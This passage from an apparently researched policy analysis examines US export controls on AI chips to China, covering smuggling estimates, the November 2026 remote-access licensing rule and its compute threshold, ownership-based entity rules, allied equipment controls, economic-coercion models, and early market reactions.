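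*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, excluding those Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and is based on its own model of where each AI chip is made and where it goes. Outsiders can't check the model without buying access, and the estimate has no published error range.

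At about one kilowatt each, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.5 million H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate. The number of H100-equivalents would be higher because newer chips do more computing per watt. But Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, so both could be right if smuggling grew quickly in 2026.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) offers some public evidence for the claim. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the next country on the route, whereas China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Comparing the two countries' figures therefore avoids the problem that intermediate stops caused in the trade maps described earlier.

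The mismatch alone doesn't show that the servers contain restricted chips, since the customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. They estimate the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026, over four times the value in the Supermicro case.

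The price argument is fairly convincing evidence that many of these are AI servers. It is weaker evidence of smuggling, because a licensed sale of an older model could look the same in the statistics. Nanos and colleagues also believe the largest source is re-export from the United States, which would make Southeast Asia only part of the problem. Customs totals also don't show which companies handled the servers.

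Rented chips fall outside all of these counts. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, which US rules allowed until a new rule on remote access in November 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed could therefore have been important to a policy meant to deny China compute even if it never moved any chips into China.

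### Only the discovered cases are visible

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's table. However, big schemes are easier to find because they leave customs records, need a lot of power and involve many people. The table may therefore overstate how much of the trade a few big intermediaries handle, and how much a rule aimed at them would stop.

Suppose ten large schemes move 10,000 chips each and 500 small ones move 200 each, so each group moves 100,000 chips. If investigators find half of the large schemes and 2% of the small ones, they discover 50,000 chips from the large schemes and 2,000 from the small ones. Large schemes then account for 96% of the discovered chips but only half of the real total. Shutting down every large scheme would therefore stop half the trade, although it would appear to stop almost all of it if judged by the discovered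 cases.

Nobody knows how close this is to reality. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 sellers in China, many with only dozens of chips a month, so the market does include small sellers. There may also be large intermediaries that nobody has named. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, mentions a $7.5 billion gap in the chip trail that points to companies other than Megaspeed.

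Random checks would address this bias better than more investigations of suspicious companies, which would only add cases. C4ADS calls for meaningful verification of end users after a sale, and a regulator could do part of that by choosing delivered chips at random and asking to see them. If inspectors looked for 1,000 chips and could not find 30, the missing share would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point. Chips probably disappear a whole shipment at a time, so inspectors would need to sample many shipments to be that precise. They would also need permission to enter data centres in other countries. US agents had that permission at Megaspeed because Singapore's police went with them.

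## Evidence from legal texts: which firms a licensing rule can reach

American export law applies to certain goods wherever they are in the world, although American officials have no powers of search abroad. A foreign company that wants to keep buying those goods has a strong reason to obey the law.

### How US law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has authority over goods, software and technology, and over foreign companies when they handle items covered by its rules. These items include anything made in or shipped from the United States. But TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan, and many go to other Asian countries without passing through the United States.

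The foreign direct product rule treats a foreign-made item like an American one if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip meets that test, since designers use software from Cadence and Synopsys and foundries use American machines. The 2020 version was aimed at one company, Huawei, and cut it off from foundries. The version for AI chips is much broader and, as worded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, covers chips "destined to any location worldwide".

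A chip can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. For example, an accelerator shipped to a German university normally needs none. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on further facts about it, some of which are much harder for the seller to find out than others.

| What triggers the licence | Example | What the seller has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A shipment to China | The country of delivery |
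| Name of the buyer | A sale to Megaspeed, now on the Entity List | Whether the buyer is on the list |
| Buyer's parent company | A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Who is at the top of the ownership chain |
| Use | A sale to a Malaysian data centre that rents to a Chinese developer | Who the buyer's customers are, and who owns them |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the parent-company test for AI chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The test covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. In May 2026, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to clarify that the test applies even when the buyer itself is located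 elsewhere. The need for this clarification two and a half years later suggests that some sellers had missed the point or chosen to ignore it.

The Entity List can also reach a listed company's suppliers. Some listings carry a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the foreign direct product rule to goods made for the listed company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes how this requires a foundry to obtain a US licence before it manufactures for a listed Chinese chip designer. The rule reaches the foundry because it depends on American tools, even if the listed company never deals with an American firm.

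Most of these tests depend on what the seller knows. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape liability by avoiding questions, though it still can if the buyer lies convincingly.

### The rule of November 2026

For a long time the last row of the table did not apply to ordinary rentals of compute. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Because no chip crosses a border when a customer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

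The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap by licensing the chips and making the licence depend on what a data centre will do with them. It does not treat the rental as an export.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The same parent-company test decides where the customer is from. The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on the customer's headquarters, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as aimed at data centres in the arms-embargoed countries. Johnson counts more than 20 of these countries,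 including China, Iran and North Korea.

The requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer. The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer then needs a licence. According to another law firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the company with the chips had no part in the original sale. Sellers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts.

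Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For an operator outside the United States, the main threat is therefore to its next order of chips. That is serious for a cloud company that plans to grow, but would matter much less to a company set up to fill one data centre, rent it out for a few years and close.

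BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals. Its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and to whom.

A separate part of the rule adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly.

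This exemption comes closest to defining a core of firms in law. Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. But the exemption doesn't free American companies from the data-centre licence. If an American cloud company in Malaysia rents a large cluster to ByteDance, the chips still need a licence because of who uses them, even though their location doesn't require one.

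The reports that exporters must file may be as useful as the licences. They should give BIS a list of the American firms that received advanced chips in the five countries, and licence applications should provide similar information about everyone else. None of the supply maps described earlier has data this good. These records would still omit any chips that companies move secretly after delivery.

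### Twelve million units, counted in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip's speed varies with bit length, the highest result counts.

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* can be used to check the H100's TPP score. It reports that a Blackwell chip running at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second is 153% faster than the H100. The H100 therefore runs at 2,500 / 2.53, or about 988 trillion, and its TPP is 988 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing the threshold by that score gives about 760 chips. The result is the same for the H200, because IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* reports that it has the same processing performance as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

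| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 988 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Blackwell chip in a liquid-cooled GB200 rack | 2,500 | 40,000 | 300 |

A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs. Four racks have a total processing performance of about 11.5 million and need no licence, but adding a fifth raises the total to 14.4 million, which requires one. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be about 108 times the licensing threshold.

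The threshold is low, since 760 H100s is perhaps a thirtieth of what a frontier training run on the scale of GPT-4 might use. A cluster of that size draws less than a megawatt, far too little for satellites to help with enforcement. BIS will have to find these rentals through paperwork, inspections and informants.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year gets 36,400 chip-weeks of computing and stays below the threshold, while one who rents 7,000 for a week gets only 7,000 chip-weeks and exceeds it. A rule intended to limit training might have counted total computation instead, but the provider would then have to keep a running total for each customer.

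The obvious way to avoid the threshold is to split a rental among several sites, so the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten operators and connects the sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they are linked. If each site instead runs its own copy of a finished model, they may well count as ten separate data centres, in which case the developer gets 7,000 chips without a licence.

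The method becomes harder to use at larger scales. Renting 142,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the hyperscalers' capacity, in blocks of 760 would take about 187 unlinked data centres, so the rule should make very large rentals conspicuous even if it lets many small ones through. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

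### What the rule leaves out

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But they run on the same chips as other models, and a provider's billing records don't show what data a customer's model was trained on. The exemption is hard to police because a company like ByteDance does need computing power for recommender systems.

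The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, which US regulations define as transfers within a foreign country. A company that buys chips in Texas and rents them out from Texas does none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise refers to remote computing arrangements "involving data centers in third countries". So the US government may now have more legal control over a Chinese company's rentals in Malaysia than over its rentals in Virginia.

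The legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely is also disputed. Morrison Foerster say the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about it. Providers relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and a court might find that reasonable. This matters for firms such as Megaspeed, which rented chips to Alibaba before the rule existed.

### A worldwide system that BIS never enforced

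The November rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last days of the Biden administration as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easy terms for close allies, limits for most other countries and refusal for arms-embargoed ones. It also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

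The earlier rule relied on a core of large firms far more explicitly than its replacement does. A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A handful of hyperscalers would have decided where most of the world's accelerators went, within limits set by the US government.

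Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the formal repeal leaves in place both an exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Without that scope, the new data-centre licence would not reach accelerators made in Taiwan.

With the worldwide licence gone, the older requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 apply again, and they also cover the five new countries. Foundries also still have a duty from January 2025. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has official approval or there is specific evidence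 to the contrary. The November rule accepts fewer kinds of evidence when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. Because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates both fabrication and packaging, rules that in practice address this one company cover most of the world's AI chip designers.

### A rule that travels along ownership ties

An Entity List entry used to apply only to the company it named. A listed firm could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the subsidiary could keep buying until BIS noticed and listed it too. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms.

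The rule applies at every step of an ownership chain. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers both. Stakes held by several listed firms also add up, so two with 25% each are enough. This test is stricter than joint control because it applies whether or not the two would ever vote together.

In network terms, the rule turns one listed node into a cluster whose size the regulator doesn't know in advance. Sellers have to work out which firms are in it, so much of the entity resolution discussed earlier moves from BIS to companies such as Nvidia. These companies have more staff and can ask buyers for documents, but they work from the same incomplete registers as everyone else.

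People can also see how to avoid a sharp threshold, since a listed owner with exactly 50% can fall below it by selling one share to a friend. A percentage test cannot settle who a company's real owners are, which is the point in dispute with Megaspeed.

The rule applied for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends it again, sellers will have to start tracing these ownership chains after that date. The separate test for chip buyers with a Chinese ultimate parent has stayed in force throughout.

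### China's response and the trade talks

The notice extending the suspension gives no reason for it, but the timing suggests a link to trade talks between the United States and China. On the same day, 9 November 2026, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of measures against certain American companies. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) says this was part of implementing what the two countries had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. The measures came from China's "unreliable entity list", to which it had added 11 American entities in April 2025. Firms on that list may not trade with China or make new investments there.

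Any state that controls a chokepoint can write a foreign direct product rule, and China has also borrowed from American methods. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and much chipmaking equipment. These would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and they included their own 50% ownership test. China suspended the controls the following month, when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

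The remote-access rule came a week after the two extensions, and China reacted at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

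The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction has some merit. International law accepts that a state may regulate its own companies abroad, but a claim over a Taiwanese factory based on its ownership of American machines is more contentious. The claim works mainly because the factory needs those machines serviced and replaced. If China or anyone else builds a production line without American technology, the United States will lose both its legal claim and its practical leverage.

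Disagreement inside the US government is a more immediate threat to stable controls. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Farrell and Newman say a state needs suitable institutions as well as jurisdiction. That condition is harder to meet when the agency that enforces a rule did not write it and its department had reasons to delay.

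### What allied governments control

The Netherlands has the simplest and probably the strongest position. ASML cannot export an EUV machine without a Dutch licence, and the government has not allowed one to go to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's previous-generation machines. Japan introduced licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rules do not name China, though China is the largest market they affect.

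Washington encouraged these controls partly by threatening to act alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended US authority over chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, though not South Korea or Taiwan. An ally with its own controls could keep US officials out of its companies' export decisions. Some US senators want to go further. ABC News reports that their bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

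South Korea matters mostly because of memory chips. The same American rule introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, so SK Hynix and Samsung need US permission to sell it to China even when they make it in Korea. Both companies are also exposed to US controls through their large factories in China, which use American equipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the standing approvals under which they supplied those factories.

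Taiwan has a list of foreign companies that need a permit to receive sensitive goods, and added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to it in June 2025. The list is valuable because accelerators ship from Taiwan, so Taiwanese customs officers can stop an illegal shipment before it leaves, whereas the United States can punish TSMC or Nvidia afterwards.

Countries further along the route cooperate less. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips, and companies have to give 30 days' notice. The rule does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers. Singapore enforces only its own laws, and ABC News reports that Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed concerned "potential false declarations" about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia.

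The November rule puts pressure on such governments by listing possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. BIS tried a friendlier arrangement in 2024, under which approved foreign data centres could receive chips under one general authorisation, provided the host government assured Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Threats can produce a permit system quickly, but they are less likely to produce the inspectors needed to run it well, since a host government that resents the rule can comply on paper and inspect very little.

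### Checking the customers

A licensing rule depends on somebody knowing who uses the chips. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. The rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect ownership by anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

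Customer checks have also become a condition of selling chips to China directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows licensed sales of chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 at about 15,800. Buyers must have procedures to stop unauthorised remote access. The policy makes the regime look rather uneven, because BIS may license a Chinese company to own H200s in China, while that company's supplier in Malaysia needs a licence to rent it more than 760 of them.

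These duties arise from the shipment of a chip, whereas general customer checks would tie them to the cloud service. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such checks for American cloud companies, based partly on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The checks would have covered data centres inside the United States, which the November rule does not.

Congress could give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating remote access. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to cover it, according to ABC News. BIS could then regulate a rental directly, without tying the licence to an export or a transfer of hardware. Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips and would let Congress review licences for sales to China.

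Checks by the big American clouds would miss a front company that rents from a smaller foreign provider. A host government can require those smaller providers to run checks. The United States can get them to do so only by threatening their chip supply, or by making Nvidia and the server makers ask for them on its behalf.

### Which state can license which layer

The US government can regulate all five hyperscalers without a treaty, although their data centres abroad must also obey local law. The chokepoints further upstream are spread across several countries, but the foreign direct product rule gives the US some authority over most of them.

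This overlap makes it easier to deny chips to a rival, because any one state with authority over an irreplaceable layer can block a sale, even if the others would have allowed it. It helps less with an agreed limit on everyone's training, because the United States would have to apply the limit to its own companies, and no other state in the table could easily make it do so. The Dutch or Taiwanese governments could in principle cut off the supply of machines or chips, but this would do enormous damage to ASML or TSMC and to their own relations with Washington.

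| Layer | Leading firms | State with direct authority | Other legal holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States | Few |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | United States, through American parts and technology |
| Older lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan | United States, though its 2024 equipment rule spares both countries |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | United States over the Korean firms, through the foreign direct product rule |
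| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | United States, through the foreign direct product rule |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, AMD | United States | Taiwan, when chips leave its factories |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States | United States, through the chips inside; countries where the plants are |
| Large cloud and data-centre companies | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | Countries that host their data centres |
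| Smaller clouds in Southeast Asia | Megaspeed and many others | Country of registration and country of the data centre | United States, mainly through future chip supplies |
| Chinese chip designers and developers | Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek | China | United States and its allies, through foreign chips, memory, equipment and rentals |

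## Evidence from what happened after controls were imposed

Legal authority over upstream firms is useful only if pressure on them changes what happens further down the chain. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this formally, and their models can be compared with what has happened since October 2022, when the United States began restricting chip sales to China under general rules.

### What survives the trip downstream

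*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) treats the AI industry as a directed network, with an edge from each model or dataset to whatever developers build from it. The paper leaves compute for future work, so its results apply to chips only by analogy.

One set of experiments tested how a restriction built into one model affects a second developer who adapts it. The researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. During training they penalised the base models for treating pictures with land and water backgrounds differently, then adapted each model using a range of further penalties. The stronger the original penalty, the more accuracy the adapted models lost for a given level of fairness between the two backgrounds. An accompanying proof shows that the second developer can undo the original restriction, but then does worse on its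 other aims.

The proof assumes that the second developer can reweight the base model's features but can't replace the model. That assumption doesn't hold for a cloud company that can switch to another chip supplier. The analogy therefore supports controls at chokepoints, such as EUV lithography, much better than controls at layers that are merely concentrated.

Hopkins and colleagues also studied chains of firms in which each firm has to explain its model's decisions using explanations from the firm before it. They proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and in their simulations explanations got worse as chains grew longer or had more branches. Customer checks have a similar weakness. If four intermediaries each pass on the user's true identity 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chip seller gets the right name only 66% of the time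 (0.9⁴).

### When threats work better together

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how a dominant state, or hegemon, gets foreign firms to do things it can't legally order. Firms in the model buy inputs from suppliers and can cheat them by not paying in full. A cheated supplier never sells to that firm again. The hegemon's special ability is to coordinate suppliers, so that a firm that cheats one loses several. The model assumes that the hegemon makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, that everyone has full information, and that the hegemon can threaten only through its own firms and their direct customers.

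Suppose a firm is worth 100 with two suppliers, 90 with either one alone and nothing without them. Acting separately, each supplier can threaten it with a loss of only 10. If cheating either supplier means losing both, the firm stands to lose 100. But if the firm needs both inputs, as an accelerator designer needs both a foundry and memory, each supplier can threaten the full 100 alone, so acting together adds nothing.

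The best theoretical case for caring about a rich club is probably that coordination adds leverage where suppliers can replace one another, as cloud providers can. It adds little at a chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their model, the hegemon never loses by combining all the threats it can. But they assume that the hegemon can coordinate these threats, and don't explain how it gets competing companies to cooperate.

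The foreign firm complies only if it would lose less by complying than by refusing. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the hegemon's "micro-power". They use "macro-power" for the value of the firm's compliance to the hegemon, which can far exceed the firm's loss. Their example is the US campaign against Huawei's telecoms equipment in Europe. If such equipment is more useful when others use it too, each European firm that drops Huawei also makes its equipment less attractive to buyers the US can't pressure.

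In a March presentation, Maggiori (2026) applied the model to ASML. The US demands that ASML stop selling to Chinese customers such as the foundry SMIC, and threatens to apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML if it refuses. Under the model, ASML complies as long as its Chinese sales are worth less to it than the rule would cost it.

The model fits ASML or a data centre in Malaysia better than it fits China. ASML can keep its American suppliers by doing what the US government asks, but a Chinese developer can't gain unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips by complying, because the control is meant to deny it those chips.

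### How a target reduces its dependence

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) is closer to China's side of the problem. In its model, governments move first and can subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict foreign inputs. The hegemon then makes its demands, and firms decide whether to accept them.

The simplest version of the model covers financial services, which become more useful as more firms adopt them. In this version, every country cuts itself off completely from the hegemon's system, because the hegemon would take all the gains from using it, and using it would leave the home alternative smaller and less productive. Every country ends up worse off than if there had been no hegemon and no need for defences. In the general version, countries reduce their dependence without necessarily cutting every tie.

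Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input. If a country buys all of an input abroad, their formula makes its loss from a cut-off proportional to −ln(1 − s), where s is the share the hegemon controls. This value falls by 1.1, from 3.0 to 1.9, when the share drops from 95% to 85%, but by only 0.18 when the share drops from 50% to 40%. Diversifying by ten points therefore removes about six times as much of the hegemon's power when its share starts at 95% as when it starts at 50%.

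So Huawei can weaken American leverage without matching Nvidia. The formula assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices, which isn't true of China. It also assumes that the hegemon can't cut off the alternative supplier too, which is only partly true of Huawei because Chinese chipmakers still use foreign equipment and memory.

In this model, a hegemon can benefit from promising to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. This is roughly the argument for selling China somewhat older chips such as the H200. But the promise works only if others believe it, and a Chinese company that has seen the US rules change every few months has good reason to keep a second supplier.

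### Nvidia and Huawei in China

The first rules changed what Nvidia sold in China more than how much it sold. Nvidia designed slower chips, the A800 and H800, to stay within the October 2022 limits. When the United States tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20. Nvidia's annual reports show revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rising from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Its sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of the total fell from 21% to 13%. These figures include gaming cards and other products that the controls did not cover.

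Legal sales of AI chips to China paused after the United States tightened controls on the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI says this pause is why Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China. The ranking uses the chips' rated speed and leaves out smuggled and rented chips, an omission that makes a large difference.

| Source of chips in China, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
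| Huawei | 710,000 |
| Nvidia, official purchases | 400,000 |
| Nvidia, official purchases plus Epoch AI's central estimate of diversion | 1,060,000 |
| The same, across Epoch AI's range for diversion | 690,000–2,000,000 |

Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the legal market, but if Epoch's central estimate of diversion is right, Nvidia was still the largest source overall. Huawei would be ahead only if diversion was near the bottom of Epoch's range, and counting rented chips would add to Nvidia's total. Chinese developers as a whole still depended on Nvidia.

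Huawei's chip production capacity is also hard to estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if all of them were its best chip, rated at about 0.8 H100-equivalents, the total would be at most 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Epoch's total for Huawei. Either Huawei had most of its chips before 2025, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

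Some of Huawei's early chips were not Chinese-made. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Counting all of Huawei's chips as Chinese-made would therefore exaggerate how far Chinese factories have replaced foreign ones.

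Nvidia's position in the legal market could recover quickly. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that the company was preparing to export H200s to China. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so if both governments allowed the sales, about 310,000 of them would bring Nvidia level with Huawei's end-of-2025 total.

### Renting what companies could not buy

Chinese companies also adapted by renting Nvidia chips outside China. Chip Briefing describes this as a widely known loophole used for many Chinese AI models. Public figures on these rentals are poor. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, reports that Chinese firms gained access to more than 2,300 Blackwell chips through offshore rentals. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster alone was about sixteen times that size, so 2,300 is far too low a figure for the whole trade.

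Renting chips weakens a control less permanently than smuggling them does, because the provider can still cut off the customer's access. A company that rents Nvidia chips also keeps writing software for them, so it is more exposed to a later cut-off than a company that has switched to Huawei. Before November 2026, the controls had pushed some Chinese demand into rentals that the United States could still stop by changing the law.

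The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl. The BIS rule came ten months later. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that it closes the remote-access loophole. The rule closes the largest part of that loophole, but Nanos and colleagues also note a gap for data centres inside the United States.

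### The first two weeks of the November rule

Companies and banks reacted before the licensing deadline. Nanos and colleagues, writing on 4 December 2026, cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

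SemiAnalysis, which published that article, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about five times the value of the chips for ByteDance's Malaysian cluster ($2.5 billion). The comparison is loose, because "cloud business" could include several years of rental income as well as hardware.

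The $12.58 billion figure is an early count by one research firm, and it combines delays with cancellations. Delayed projects may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, or with a tenant from another country, and cancelled ones may be replaced by projects in China that use Huawei chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep inference overseas. If they do, Chinese companies would lose less compute than the figure suggests.

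Still, the speed of the response is good evidence that a few upstream firms can change what happens downstream. Nvidia and two server makers apparently stopped shipments to much of Southeast Asia within about two weeks, while BIS took at least 17 months to list Megaspeed after inspecting it. But suppliers may also restrict more than the rule requires. The rule requires licences and does not ban sales to Malaysia, yet a supplier that fears penalties may stop serving the whole country, including hospitals and universities with no Chinese connection.

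Fear of the rule may not be the only cause. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule came amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. BIS also put Megaspeed on the Entity List four days after the rule took effect. A cautious server maker might have held back shipments that month even without a new licence requirement.

The next few months should be more informative. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive, and the licensing deadline for data centres is in February. If BIS grants most applications, much of the delayed business could return.

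### Bought time, faster substitution or weak enforcement

Supporters of the controls can point to Epoch AI's finding that China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen, and to chip smuggling. Smugglers charge extra and their customers run legal risks, so few companies would use them if Huawei's chips were equally good and easy to get. This is fairly strong evidence that the controls made advanced compute scarcer in China.

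China's falling share is weaker evidence, because American hyperscalers have been spending heavily on data centres, mostly for reasons unrelated to China. If China's stock doubled in a year while everyone else's tripled, its share would fall by about a third even if no Chinese company had trouble buying chips.

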